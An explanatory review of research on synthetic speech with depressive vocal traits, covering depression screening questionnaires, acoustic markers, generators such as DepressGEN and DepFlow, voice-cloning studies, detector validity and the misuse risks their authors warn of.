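# Misuse risks of synthetic speech that imitates depressive symptoms

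## Depression in the voice and the warning about imitating it

Synthetic depressive speech is computer-generated or computer-altered speech with acoustic traits that studies associate with depression, such as longer pauses or a quieter voice. Researchers produce it chiefly to train depression detectors, models that estimate from a recording whether a speaker is depressed, because recordings of real patients are private and scarce. In *DepFlow*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (January 2026) described one such generator, a text-to-speech system with a setting for how severe the depression in the voice should be. They ended the paper by warning that the system could be misused for fabrication, unintentionally reinforce cultural stereotypes of depression, and cause psychological harm. As safeguards, they suggested transparent governance, informed consent, careful handling of sensitive speech data,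 and either provenance tracking, which attaches a record of origin to a file, or watermarking, which hides an identifying signal in it.

The warning holds only if depression has audible signs that a machine can copy. The evidence for this is uneven, partly because of what researchers count as depression.

### Depression and its questionnaires

The World Health Organization (WHO) page *Depression* describes the illness as low mood, or a loss of pleasure or interest in activities, that lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Sleep and appetite may change, and tiredness, poor concentration, low self-worth and thoughts of dying are common. WHO estimates that 332 million people had depression in 2021.

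In research, the reference standard for a diagnosis is a semi-structured interview. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* explains that trained diagnosticians with clinical experience ask about symptoms, apply their own judgment and rule out other explanations, such as another illness that causes the same symptoms.

The Patient Health Questionnaire is much quicker. On its nine-question form, the PHQ-9, people rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. Mild symptoms start at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The PHQ-8 omits the question about thoughts of death or self-harm, so its maximum total is 24. Researchers commonly treat 10 as the threshold for probable depression on both forms.

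*Performance evaluation of a novel screening tool for depressive episodes in COMISA* cites a pooled analysis of about 44,500 people that tested this threshold. A PHQ-9 total of 10 or more caught 88% of the people whom a semi-structured interview identified as depressed, and a lower total correctly cleared 86% of the others. Those are good figures for a screening form, but a score of 10 or more is not a diagnosis. Among 1,000 adults of whom 50 are depressed, which is about the worldwide rate, the questionnaire flags 44 of the 50. It also flags 133 of the 950 who are not depressed, so only one flagged person in four has the illness. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* also found a loose match between questionnaire and interview in 4,483 German adults, using a different scoring rule and a fully scripted interview. Of the people the questionnaire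 classified as depressed, 54.5% were also depressed according to the interview, and the questionnaire identified only 37.9% of the people the interview classified as depressed.

One PHQ-9 question concerns speech. *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* gives its wording as "Moving or speaking so slowly that other people could have noticed", or the opposite. The answer adds at most 3 points to the total score. A person who talks at their usual pace can still score above 10 from poor sleep, tiredness, lost appetite and poor concentration alone.

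This matters for DepFlow because Li and colleagues trained it to imitate depression with DAIC-WOZ, a corpus of 189 English-language interviews. They describe 56 of the speakers as clinically diagnosed with depression, but the labels in the corpus are PHQ-8 scores. *All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026), which uses an extended version of the corpus, reports that a score of 10 or more counts as depressed. DepFlow therefore learned to imitate the speech of people who scored high on a questionnaire, and a clinician might not have diagnosed all of them.

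### What the measurements mean

Observers have long had the impression that depressed people speak in a low, slow, hesitant and monotonous voice. According to *Using speech recognition technology to investigate the association between timing-related speech features*, researchers using tape recorders reported slower speech and longer pauses in the 1970s and 1980s. The usual explanation, set out in *Digital Phenotyping for Differential Diagnosis of Major Depressive Episode*, is that depression disturbs muscle tension and breathing, which affects the vocal folds and restricts the movements that shape speech sounds. This explanation remains an assumption. In their review, Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues found no study that had compared voice measurements in depression with brain imaging or other neurophysiological data.

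A speaker pushes air from the lungs through the vocal folds, which open and close many times a second. The throat and mouth shape the resulting buzz into vowels and consonants. Each common voice measurement describes part of this process.

*Pitch*, or fundamental frequency, is the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close, in hertz (Hz). Studies report its average and how much it varies; a voice whose pitch hardly varies sounds monotonous. *Loudness* is the perceived volume of the voice, and in a recording it also depends on the microphone's distance from the speaker. *Pauses* are the silences between stretches of speech. Researchers count them, time them, or express them as a share of the recording.

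*Formants* are peaks in the sound spectrum at the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify. The two lowest largely determine which vowel a listener hears. If the tongue and jaw move less, the vowels become more alike and the speech sounds less distinct.

The remaining three measures describe irregularity in the vibration of the vocal folds. *Jitter* is variation in the length of successive cycles, and *shimmer* is variation in their strength. In a voice at 200 Hz, each cycle lasts 5 milliseconds, so a jitter of 0.5% means that neighbouring cycles differ by an average of 0.025 milliseconds. No one hears each of these differences separately, but a lot of jitter makes a voice sound rough. The *harmonics-to-noise ratio* compares the energy of the regular vibration with that of the noise around it, and a low ratio usually goes with a breathy or hoarse voice.

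### How firm the link is

*Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, October 2026) is the broadest recent survey of the evidence. This scoping review covers 68 studies, 56 of them on depression, and records the direction in which each trait tended to change.

| Trait | Usual direction in depression | Studies measuring it (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech rate | Slower | 19 |
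| Pauses | Longer or more frequent | 27 |
| Loudness | Quieter | 38 |
| Pitch | Lower on average, or less variable | 47 |
| Prosody (melody and rhythm) | Flatter | 21 |
| Formants | Variable | 28 |
| Jitter | Variable, often higher | 24 |
| Shimmer | Variable, often higher | 23 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | Variable, often lower | 23 |

The counts show how often researchers looked, but they are little guide to the quality of the studies, because Uy and colleagues did not grade them for bias. Half of the studies had about a hundred participants or fewer. The studies also defined depression differently, by diagnosis, clinician's rating or questionnaire, so two studies that agree may not have found the same thing.

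The larger weakness is that only 2 of the 68 studies tested their findings on an independent sample or a different dataset. Sixty used only internal validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold back some of their own recordings, fit a model to the rest and test it on those held back. Researchers can detect this way that a model has memorised its examples, but not that it depends on the microphone, the room or the interview questions, because those are the same in both sets of recordings.

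Some results have generalised better. Uy and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cummins and others that associated slower speech and lower vocal intensity with more severe depression across several languages and countries, and a randomised trial in which pauses and timing tracked the response to treatment. The evidence linking timing and loudness to depression is therefore reasonable, at least as a tendency across groups of people.

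The evidence that depression affects average pitch is much weaker. *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment*, a meta-analysis published in April 2026 by Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues, pooled the six studies with usable pitch figures for both cases and controls. The depressed groups spoke 1.82 Hz lower on average (p = 0.56). If depression had no effect on average pitch, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. For a voice at 150 Hz, 1.82 Hz is about a fifth of a semitone.

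Six studies cannot prove that there is no effect. Only three of them reported pitch by sex, which matters because men speak lower than women, so the mix of sexes in a group shifts its average. Pooling men and women can also hide opposite differences. In one of the three, from Portugal, women with depressive symptoms spoke about 10 Hz lower than other women, while men with symptoms spoke about 27 Hz higher than other men. In another, from Turkey, the "cases" were adults with rheumatoid arthritis. Of the 17 studies in the wider review, Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues rated one as strong, eight as moderate and eight as weak. But they conclude that pitch "offers a promising avenue for early detection", which is more than their figures support. Their result does not establish whether pitch becomes less *variable* in depression, and it does not cover pauses or loudness, which they did not pool.

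Jitter, shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio are no more reliable as signs of depression. Li and colleagues expect shimmer to rise and the harmonics-to-noise ratio to fall as the voice becomes unstable and breathier in depression. But in an Iranian study that Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues tabulate, 30 women with major depression had lower shimmer and a higher ratio than 30 women without it. One small study does not overturn the general tendency, but a generator that raises shimmer to imitate more severe depression is copying a pattern that many patients may not show.

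### Sadness, tiredness and a naturally flat voice

Even the better-supported traits are not unique to depression. A man who is sad but not depressed might speak as quietly at his father's funeral as a depressed patient does, then laugh over old photographs a week later.

In *Acoustic differences between healthy and depressed people*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues recorded 47 patients with diagnosed major depression and 57 people without it in 12 situations in Beijing. The participants talked about video clips, answered questions, read texts aloud and described pictures, and each task had a happy, a neutral and a sad version. The patients were quieter in all 12 situations, even when describing the most wonderful moments of their lives, and the difference was large by the usual statistical conventions. Two more abstract measures of the sound spectrum also differed in every situation. The other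 differences varied with the situation, and between 3 and 8 of the 25 measures stood out each time. Quietness that persists whatever the subject of conversation thus looks more like depression than like sadness. But this is a difference between group averages, measured with a fixed microphone in a laboratory, so it does not show whether a single quiet voice on the telephone belongs to a depressed person.

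Tiredness is harder to separate from depression because it is also a common symptom of it. A nurse at the end of a night shift may speak slowly and lose her thread between sentences. If she sounds like herself after a day's sleep, fatigue explains the change, but a listener could not tell that from a recording made that morning. *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity* followed patients during a depressive episode and found that longer pauses and slower speech went with worse depression, but also with low energy and negative mood in general. Uy and colleagues found few studies of fatigue, one of which reported changes in the harmonics-to-noise ratio over a night without sleep.

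Some people have always spoken flatly. A teacher known for his deadpan delivery may have no depressive symptoms, but a detector without earlier recordings of him cannot establish that this is his ordinary voice. Dumpala, Dikaios and colleagues (2023), in *Manifestation of depression in speech*, showed that the signs of depression overlap with the characteristics software uses to recognise a speaker. Uy and colleagues describe how this overlap caused a practical problem in one clinical sample, where most of the variation that a speech model captured came from the speakers' sex and identity, and less came from depression. They also report that models built on a patient's own earlier recordings predicted changes in severity better than models applied to strangers, which did little better than chance. The useful comparison for the teacher is therefore with earlier recordings of his own voice.

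Other illnesses can affect the voice in similar ways. Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues note that depression and Parkinson's disease share some acoustic features, possibly because both slow a person's movements.

### Recognisable to whom

Li and colleagues describe the traits that DepFlow alters as "clinically recognized" correlates of depression. The phrase could mean that a clinician, a depression detector or an ordinary listener would recognise depression in the voice, and each of these claims would need its own evidence.

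Clinicians listen to how patients speak, and a monotonous voice may well prompt a question about mood, but it is less clear whether they can identify depression from the voice alone. In *A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech*, Feng and Chaspari (2024) asked ten graduate students, mostly in clinical psychology, to judge four DAIC-WOZ interviews whose speakers had PHQ-8 scores of 3, 7, 12 and 16. Some of the students also saw a detector's estimate. One said that whatever probability it gave, she would still have to confirm the diagnosis against the criteria in the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. Another thought that people with an unusual cadence would be hard to judge until the software had learned their speech patterns. Feng and Chaspari don't report how often the students were right, and even those figures would not show how well the students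 could judge from the voice alone, because they had subtitles and could follow what the speakers said. There is even less evidence for DepFlow, because Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated its severity scale against clinicians' ratings.

A depression detector's accuracy is hard to interpret because the detector may be relying on cues other than the speaker's voice. Jouaiti and Ma tested for this problem, which they call a Clever Hans effect, after the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. They trained classifiers on 275 interviews from the extended DAIC corpus, using either the full recording, only its first second, or only the stretches without speech. In 84% of the recordings the first second contained no detectable speech, and in the rest it often contained the interviewer. With one common type of speech embedding (a list of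 numbers by which a model represents a recording), the classifiers scored 0.74 in all three conditions on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. With a set of 88 standard voice measurements, they scored 0.75 on the full recording, 0.75 on the first second and 0.66 on silence.

About three quarters of the speakers in the corpus are not depressed, and a program that always answered "not depressed" would score roughly 0.66. The classifiers were therefore weak even when given the whole interview, which makes it less surprising that silence did nearly as well. The scores of 0.74 and 0.75 from a second of near-silence are still troubling, though they come from a test group of only about 55 people. Jouaiti and Ma do not claim to have found the source of the cue. It could be background noise, the recording equipment or something else that happened to differ between the groups. A detector that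 labels a synthetic voice "depressed" may be responding to the same thing, so that label is poor evidence that the voice sounds depressed to anyone.

Lay listeners compare a voice with the depressed people they have known or seen on screen, and with expectations that differ between cultures. A recording full of sighs could convince a relative or an employer even if it had few of the traits in the table above. A patient whose only audible change is slightly longer pauses could convince nobody. Li and colleagues leave listening tests to future work, so it is unknown whether people hear DepFlow's severe setting as depression, fatigue, or just a dull voice.

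The risks in the warning depend on the audience. Li and colleagues recommend speech for screening partly because it is "relatively difficult to intentionally manipulate", but this advantage shrinks once software can manipulate speech.

- **Fabrication** is making or altering speech so that it serves as false evidence about a person's mental state, whether the audience is a clinician, a detector or a lay listener.
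- **Stereotype reinforcement** is the spread of a narrow idea of how depressed people sound, through synthetic voices that keep repeating it.
- **Psychological harm** is distress or worsening health in people who hear such speech, or whose voice or illness it imitates.

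## How speech with depressive traits is generated

Synthetic speech is meant to relieve a shortage of training recordings, which *DepressGEN* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes to privacy rules, ethical concerns and the cost of labelling. The two public corpora it names, EATD and DAIC-WOZ, each contain fewer than sixty depressed speakers. Companies hold much larger collections. Polle, Parsons and colleagues (2026) had recordings of 30,537 English speakers for *Synthetic Speech, Real Signal*, but they note that nearly all collections of this size are in English and closed to other researchers.

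Researchers can also use synthetic speech to test whether a detector responds to voices or to words, by generating the same text in hundreds of existing voices without recording the speakers again. Psychotherapy teachers can use it to simulate patients, so that students can practise without putting real patients at risk.

A programmer can produce audible speech with depressive traits by editing an ordinary synthetic voice with fixed rules, training a generator on recordings labelled for depression severity, or cloning a depressed person's voice along with its depressive traits. Some synthetic training data cannot be played to a listener because it consists of altered features inside a detector, as in *Counterfactual Augmentation for Speech-based Depression Detection under Data Scarcity* (Zuo and Mak, 2025).

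### Rules applied to an ordinary synthetic voice

DepressGEN uses a rule-based method. Liang and colleagues took questions from EATD, a corpus of interviews with 162 student volunteers in China, 30 of whom scored as depressed on a questionnaire. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, answer the questions as a depressed person might. Their prompts included traits taken from the medical literature, such as self-criticism, dread of the future, absolute words like "always" and "never", and complaints about tiredness and sleep. They then used ChatTTS, a text-to-speech program, to convert the answers to speech in randomly generated voices, with the pause setting turned up. This produced 48 synthetic patients.

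Three edits to the sound followed. The first flattens the loudness. The program measures the level L of each short frame of audio in decibels (dB) and compares it with a threshold T. It leaves frames at or below the threshold alone and turns louder ones down by

G = (1 − 1/R) × (L − T),

where R is the compression ratio. Liang and colleagues set T to −20 dB and R to 3. A frame at −8 dB is 12 dB above the threshold, so the program lowers it by two thirds of 12, or 8 dB, to −16 dB. A frame at −20 dB stays where it is. The gap between an emphasised word and a quieter one thus shrinks from 12 dB to 4 dB.

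The second edit removes all sound above 3,000 Hz. This muffles the voice and removes most of the energy from consonants such as "s". The pitch does not change, because the vocal folds vibrate at a few hundred hertz at most, although Liang and colleagues describe the result as a deeper voice. A traditional telephone line, which carries frequencies up to about 3,400 Hz, has nearly the same effect on every caller's voice. None of the traits that Uy and colleagues tabulated requires this muffling.

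The third edit slows the speech to 0.8 times its original speed, so 10 seconds becomes 12.5 seconds. The program stretches only the faster passages, so a whole answer lengthens by less than 25%. The paper's formula for this step, y(t) = x(0.8t), describes playing a recording more slowly, which would also lower the pitch by almost four semitones. Liang and colleagues call the step time-stretching, but the usual time-stretching methods don't change the pitch.

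The last step is to filter the synthetic samples. Liang and colleagues trained a depression detector on EATD and used it to estimate, for each sample, the probability p that the speaker is depressed. The program then compares p with a random number θ between 0 and 1, but the paper gives two contradictory rules for which samples to keep. In the text, the program keeps a sample if θ is smaller than p, so it keeps a sample with p = 0.9 nine times out of ten. In equation 6, it keeps a sample if p is smaller than or equal to θ, so it keeps the same sample one time in ten. The rule in the text favours samples that the detector considers depressed, while the equation favours the others. The text fits the filter's stated purpose, so the equation is probably a misprint, but the published results don't show which rule the program used.

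Liang and colleagues measured the benefit with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of depressed people a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. They tested only on real recordings.

| What the detector received | Trained on real data only | With synthetic patients, no filter | With synthetic patients, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.65 | not reported | 0.75 |
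| Sound | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The largest gain came from the text. Without the filter, the edited voices did not improve the sound-based detector, which suggests that such rules capture little of what distinguishes the real depressed speakers in EATD. Every synthetic speaker in the training data was also "depressed", so the detector may have learned in part to recognise ChatTTS, which would not help with real recordings.

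With the filter, the sound-based score rose by 0.03, which is very little for a corpus with 30 depressed volunteers. The detector found about 24 of them and raised about 39 alarms in total. If one of the correct alarms had been false, the score would have been about 0.67. Liang and colleagues give no margin of error and do not report whether they excluded the volunteers in each test group from the filter's training data. If they did not exclude them, the filter could have passed on information about those volunteers.

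### A severity control learned from recordings

Li and colleagues, who issued the warning about misuse, built DepFlow to learn from the DAIC-WOZ dataset how speech changes with the PHQ-8 score, so it needs no list of traits. An encoder reduces a recording to a depression embedding, which a text-to-speech model takes as an extra input. A severity scale converts a chosen PHQ-8 score into such an embedding.

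The encoder builds on WavLM, a general-purpose speech model that turns each short frame of a recording into a list of numbers. The encoder weights the frames by learned importance, takes their average and spread, and compresses the result to 32 numbers. From these, it must predict which of five PHQ-8 severity bands the speaker belongs to. It makes four yes-or-no decisions, in effect whether the severity is at least mild, at least moderate, and so on.

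Each participant has one voice and one PHQ-8 score, so an encoder trained only on this task could learn to recognise the voice and memorise the score without learning anything about depression. Li and colleagues therefore attached two further classifiers to the 32 numbers, one to identify the speaker and one to identify the speech sounds. Training normally adjusts every part of a network to reduce its errors. Here a *gradient reversal layer* flips the sign of the adjustment as it passes from these two classifiers back into the encoder. This trains the encoder to make the classifiers fail, while the classifiers are still trained to identify the speaker and the sounds. In the total training error, the severity task has a weight of 1.0, compared with 0.2 for hiding the speaker and 0.1 for hiding the speech sounds.

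The removal succeeded only in part. When Li and colleagues used the embeddings to decide whether two recordings came from the same person, the equal error rate was 35.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so a good deal of the speaker's identity remains, although Li and colleagues call the separation successful. A simple linear model could also recover about a fifth of the variation in a standard set of speech-content features. The depression signal in the embeddings, which the rest of the system amplifies, is modest. The embeddings reached an AUC of 0.693, which means that given one depressed and one non-depressed speaker, they rank the pair correctly about 69% of the time.

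More data might not solve the problem as long as each patient supplies only one voice. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) addresses the same problem in dysarthria, speech that is unclear because the speaker has poor control of the muscles involved. It uses voice conversion, a step with no counterpart in DepFlow, to re-create each impaired recording in the voices of healthy speakers and each healthy recording in the voices of impaired speakers. As a result, the same articulation occurs in many voices, and the same voice occurs with and without the impairment.

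Emotional speech is easier to generate than depressed speech, because an actor can record the same sentence in a neutral and a sad voice within a minute. *CoCoEmo* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to find a "steering vector", the average difference between a speech model's internal activity for the emotional and neutral versions. Adding a multiple of the vector for sadness during generation makes the voice sadder without changing the words. Weighted sums of several vectors produce mixed emotions, and the voice can contradict the text, as when someone says "I'm fine" in a frustrated tone. *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines one such generator by changing only its emotional reference while keeping the text and speaker fixed. It traces most of the effect to 23 to 27 internal components per emotion, about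 5% of those considered, and shows that these components change the pitch, energy and brightness of the speech. Depression has no equivalent matched pairs, because nobody can record the same patient depressed and recovered on one afternoon. Existing tools can therefore control sadness, often as actors perform it, more precisely than DepFlow can control depression.

#### From embedding to speech

To generate the speech, Li and colleagues adapted Matcha-TTS, an existing text-to-speech model. The model converts the text into a sequence of speech sounds and estimates how long each should last. A decoder then produces a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech has at each frequency over time, and a separate program turns the chart into a waveform.

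The decoder learns by *flow matching*. In training, it receives mixtures of random noise and a real spectrogram and predicts the direction from the noise to the spectrogram, which is roughly the spectrogram minus the noise. To generate speech, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions in small steps until it produces a spectrogram. Li and colleagues first trained the model on speech from 110 English speakers without information about depression, then continued training on DAIC-WOZ with the depression embeddings added.

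The embedding enters through a technique called *FiLM* (feature-wise linear modulation). A small network converts the embedding into a scale γ and a shift β for each channel in each block of the decoder. The block then replaces every value h in that channel by

ĥ = γh + β.

With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for instance, a value of 2.0 becomes 1.1. The same γ and β apply to every frame of the sentence, so the control cannot adjust one word alone.

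To set the severity, Li and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each participant, then averaged the participants within each of the five PHQ-8 bands. After rescaling each average to length 1, they had five "prototypes". A user who wants a particular score s gets a position on the scale from

α(s) = (s − 12) / 12, limited to the range from −1 to 1.

A score of 0 maps to −1, a score of 12 to 0 and a score of 24 to 1, so a score of 18 maps to (18 − 12) / 12 = 0.5. The program finds the prototypes on either side of this position and blends them by moving along the arc between them, which keeps the length at 1. A simple weighted average would shorten the result. For example, the midpoint between two arrows of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart has a length of only 0.87.

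The scale is less precise than it looks. A setting of 18 is a position between group averages, and the average for the severe band comes from very few speakers.

#### What the setting changes

Li and colleagues generated each of 940 test utterances at five settings, from healthy to severe. They calculated a rank correlation between each acoustic feature and the setting, which is 1 if the feature rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step and near 0 if it has no consistent direction.

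| Feature | Mean correlation with severity | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First formant | 0.635 | 0.800 |
| Second formant | 0.604 | 0.800 |
| Ratio of silence to speech | 0.579 | 0.866 |
| Formant centralisation | −0.489 | −0.600 |
| Shimmer | 0.304 | 0.500 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | −0.259 | −0.500 |
| Jitter | −0.068 | −0.100 |
| Average pitch | 0.064 | 0.100 |
| Variation in pitch | 0.058 | 0.100 |

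Silence and formants change with the setting, while pitch and jitter hardly do. This fits the evidence from patients, which is weak for average pitch and stronger for pauses. But a rank correlation measures how consistently a feature changes, not how much. Silence would have a correlation of 1 even if it grew by an inaudible thousandth at each step.

The list omits loudness and speech rate, which are among the better-supported signs of depression. This makes the figure for silence harder to interpret. Li and colleagues describe the severity control as acting on the decoder, after the model has estimated how long each sound should last. The extra "silence" could therefore be soft passages that fall below the threshold for speech rather than longer pauses.

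The formant results are also ambiguous. Li and colleagues take them as evidence that vowels shift towards the middle of the mouth, as in lax articulation. But they do not define their measure of centralisation, and the ratio phoneticians commonly call by this name rises when vowels become more alike. If they used that ratio, the negative correlation would mean that vowels became *more* distinct as severity increased. Uy and colleagues found no consistent direction of formant change in patients.

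Li and colleagues also checked whether the five versions of an utterance were correctly ordered by severity. They passed the synthetic speech back through the encoder and found that, of two versions with different settings, the more severe one had the higher value 74.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the generator preserves the control signal. It is no evidence that the signal represents depression, because the same encoder supplied the embeddings used to generate the speech. Only independent ratings by clinicians or lay listeners could settle that question, and there are none yet.

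DepFlow's speech is intelligible. A speech-recognition program got 13.9% of the words wrong, compared with 14.1% for the original recordings. Raising the severity setting barely changes whose voice it sounds like. On a scale of similarity to the original speaker, where an identical recording would score 100, the speech scored 57.1 at the healthy setting and 56.7 at the severe one. Even at the healthy setting, though, the voice does not closely match the real speaker's.

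#### Whether it helps detectors

This work aimed to improve depression detectors. In DAIC-WOZ, depressed participants say negative things more often, so a detector can learn to rely on words. Li and colleagues used DepFlow to pair depressed-sounding voices with neutral or positive sentences, as in camouflaged depression, and added the generated speech to the training data. Three detectors improved on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for depressed and non-depressed people.

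| Detector | No synthetic data | Ordinary voice cloning | DepFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepAudioNet | 0.482 | 0.459 | 0.526 |
| NUSD | 0.514 | 0.485 | 0.577 |
| HAREN-CTC | 0.525 | 0.510 | 0.551 |

The middle column shows the most informative comparison. Li and colleagues made the same kind of mismatched speech with a general text-to-speech model, CosyVoice 2, and all three detectors got worse. DepFlow's benefit therefore came at least partly from how its speech sounds, not just from more data or more cheerful sentences.

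It is much less certain that this something was depression. The encoder, the generator and the test all relied on DAIC-WOZ, and Jouaiti and Ma's test with near-silence suggests that recordings from the extended corpus contain cues other than the voice. If some background noise correlates with high PHQ-8 scores in DAIC-WOZ, DepFlow may have learned to reproduce the noise. Its speech would then improve a detector's results on the DAIC-WOZ test but be useless in a clinic. A test on a second corpus could rule this out, but Li and colleagues did not run one.

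The improved detectors still perform poorly. NUSD found the largest share of depressed participants, 47%, up from 30%. HAREN-CTC's gain of 0.026 was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

### Copying a depressed speaker's voice

A voice cloning model takes a few seconds of someone's speech and generates new sentences in the same voice. If depression has changed that voice, the generated speech may reproduce the changes, whether or not the user wants them. This does not require any theory of how depression sounds.

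In July 2026, Polle and colleagues, most of whom work at the British company thymia, tested how well voice cloning preserves depressive traits in speech. They gave eight openly available cloning models up to ten seconds of speech from each of thousands of people who had answered a question about their mood, talked about their weekend or read a paragraph aloud. They counted speakers as depressed only if they had a PHQ-8 score of at least 10 and reported an earlier diagnosis, a stricter definition than the one in DAIC-WOZ.

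They then trained one simple classifier on the real recordings and another on the clones, and compared the two with a preservation score:

P = (AUC on clones − 0.5) / (AUC on real speech − 0.5).

Subtracting 0.5 removes the AUC that guessing would achieve. If a classifier has an AUC of 0.70 on real speech and 0.68 on clones, P is (0.68 − 0.5) / (0.70 − 0.5) = 0.90, so the clones keep 90% of the usable signal. When the clones repeated the speakers' own words, the best models kept 93 to 94% of the clinical signal, which covers both depression and anxiety.

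Part of that signal lies in the words. Polle and colleagues also had every clone read the same neutral passage. The typical preservation score fell from 95% to 66% for clones of answers about mood, but stayed at about 89% for clones of the paragraph that everyone had read aloud. The reported losses imply that the AUC on real speech was about 0.8 for the mood answers and 0.7 for the paragraph, and that the AUC for clones of the mood answers fell to about 0.7 when they read the neutral passage. The voice alone thus carries a moderate signal, and cloning preserves most of it.

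The classifier in this study was trained on clones. A second study suggests that an existing detector trained only on real people's speech might do worse. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026) reports work by the machine-learning team of the company Kintsugi. The team cloned the voices in 590 recordings, generated speech of each clone reading a passage from *Frankenstein* and another from *1984*, and ran their already trained depression detector on the results. Its AUC was 0.79 on the original recordings, 0.69 on the *Frankenstein* clones and 0.67 on the *1984* clones.

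By the thymia formula, these figures correspond to preservation scores of about 66% and 59%. The lower values have several possible causes. The detector takes only sound as input, but it was trained partly to imitate a language model that was given the transcripts, so it probably picks up some of what people say. Abramenko and colleagues add that it was not trained on synthetic speech or the intonation of people reading novels. The loss therefore cannot be attributed to cloning alone. Detection after cloning is still well above chance, even though both groups of speakers read identical words.

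All eight models in the thymia study, including CosyVoice 2, preserved a detectable signal on every task. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' conclusion that general speech generators fail to produce clinically meaningful signs of depression, which they inferred from CosyVoice 2's poor performance in their comparison. The two studies used the model differently, and Li and colleagues had only 47 people in their test group, so their result may reflect the small corpus or the way they instructed the model. The thymia result is more reliable because it is based on tens of thousands of speakers.

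Polle and colleagues found traces of the signal even when speech was cloned into another language. They cloned English speakers' voices into Japanese, trained a classifier on the clones and tested it on real Japanese speakers. With the best cloning model, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.626 for depression, compared with 0.593 for one trained on the original English recordings and 0.654 for one trained on real Japanese speech. All three figures are low, but the improvement over the English recordings also appeared when everyone read a fixed paragraph, so it did not come only from translating what people said.

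On the clinical recordings, models that reproduced a speaker's voice more faithfully tended to preserve more of the clinical signal, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.87 across the eight models. As cloning improves, it will probably copy more of a speaker's depressive traits, even in software that was not designed with depression in mind. Cloning has no severity setting, and it can carry over traits a speaker already has, while DepFlow is meant to add them to the voice of someone who lacks them.

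### Who recognises depression in the result

There is no evidence yet that lay listeners recognise depression in any of this speech. Liang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Abramenko and colleagues all judged their synthetic speech with software. Polle and colleagues considered using listener ratings to measure quality but left them out because they are subjective. That is sensible for a study about training data, but it leaves open whether a person would notice any sign of depression in the clones.

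Detectors respond to some of this speech, but usually the same detector was used to make it. DepressGEN uses a detector to select samples, so if the program follows the rule in the paper's text, that detector will necessarily classify the remaining samples as depressed. DepFlow uses the same encoder to guide the generator and to evaluate its output. Of the tests described here, only the one by Abramenko and colleagues applied a finished detector to speech made without it. Even in that test, the detector could have been responding to microphone hiss or room echo, which a clone may reproduce along with the voice.

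No clinician has judged the output of DepressGEN, DepFlow or either cloning study, but clinicians have interviewed simulated patients with synthetic voices. *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (Bossio-Botero, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes four such patients, each assigned a set of scores on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, on which an interviewer rates ten symptoms from 0 to 6. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, wrote the patients' answers, and a commercial service, ElevenLabs, spoke them. Five experienced raters interviewed all four patients without knowing the assigned scores. Their ratings differed from those scores by an average of 0.52 points per symptom. They agreed closely with each other on the totals (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), though with so few raters the true value could be anywhere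 from 0.68 to 0.99.

Experts can recognise depression of roughly the intended severity in a synthetic patient, probably from the words. The symptom scores went into the instructions for the language model, which passed plain text to the speech generator, and Bossio-Botero and colleagues describe no setting that made the voice itself sound depressed. One rater complained that a patient talked far too much for someone severely depressed, a fault in the script that changing the voice would not have fixed. The raters' totals were off by an average of 5.8 points out of 60, mostly because they judged the patients to be more ill than intended. Bossio-Botero and colleagues suspect that the language model described symptoms too vividly.

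Newer systems can follow written directions about tone. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) describes a course in which 25 psychotherapy students practised on 30 simulated patients, voiced by an OpenAI model that produces speech directly. One direction specifies a worried voice that breaks as if the patient were holding back tears. One patient, Katrina, is 24 and has depression and suicidal thoughts. The model's published instructions for her are to play down her distress, joke about herself and hesitate to accept help. They do not specify how she should sound. The trial compared ways of giving students feedback and did not assess the voices.

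For *MyMentorLLM*, Rizzi, Grecucci and Stella (2026) simulated 2,100 therapy sessions in which software played both patient and trainee therapist. Some sessions used text, some used a synthesiser that read the text aloud, and some used a model that listens and speaks directly. The simulated patients with major depression expressed significantly more sadness than chance would predict in all seven versions of the system. But Rizzi and colleagues measured sadness by counting emotional words in the transcripts, so the same lines spoken in a bright, brisk voice would have received the same score.

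## Fabrication: false evidence about a person's mental state

Li and colleagues warn of "misuse for fabrication", which could range from doctoring a voicemail to inventing a research participant. In each case, someone makes or alters a recording and passes it off as a genuine recording of a person's speech. Others then infer that person's mental state from it.

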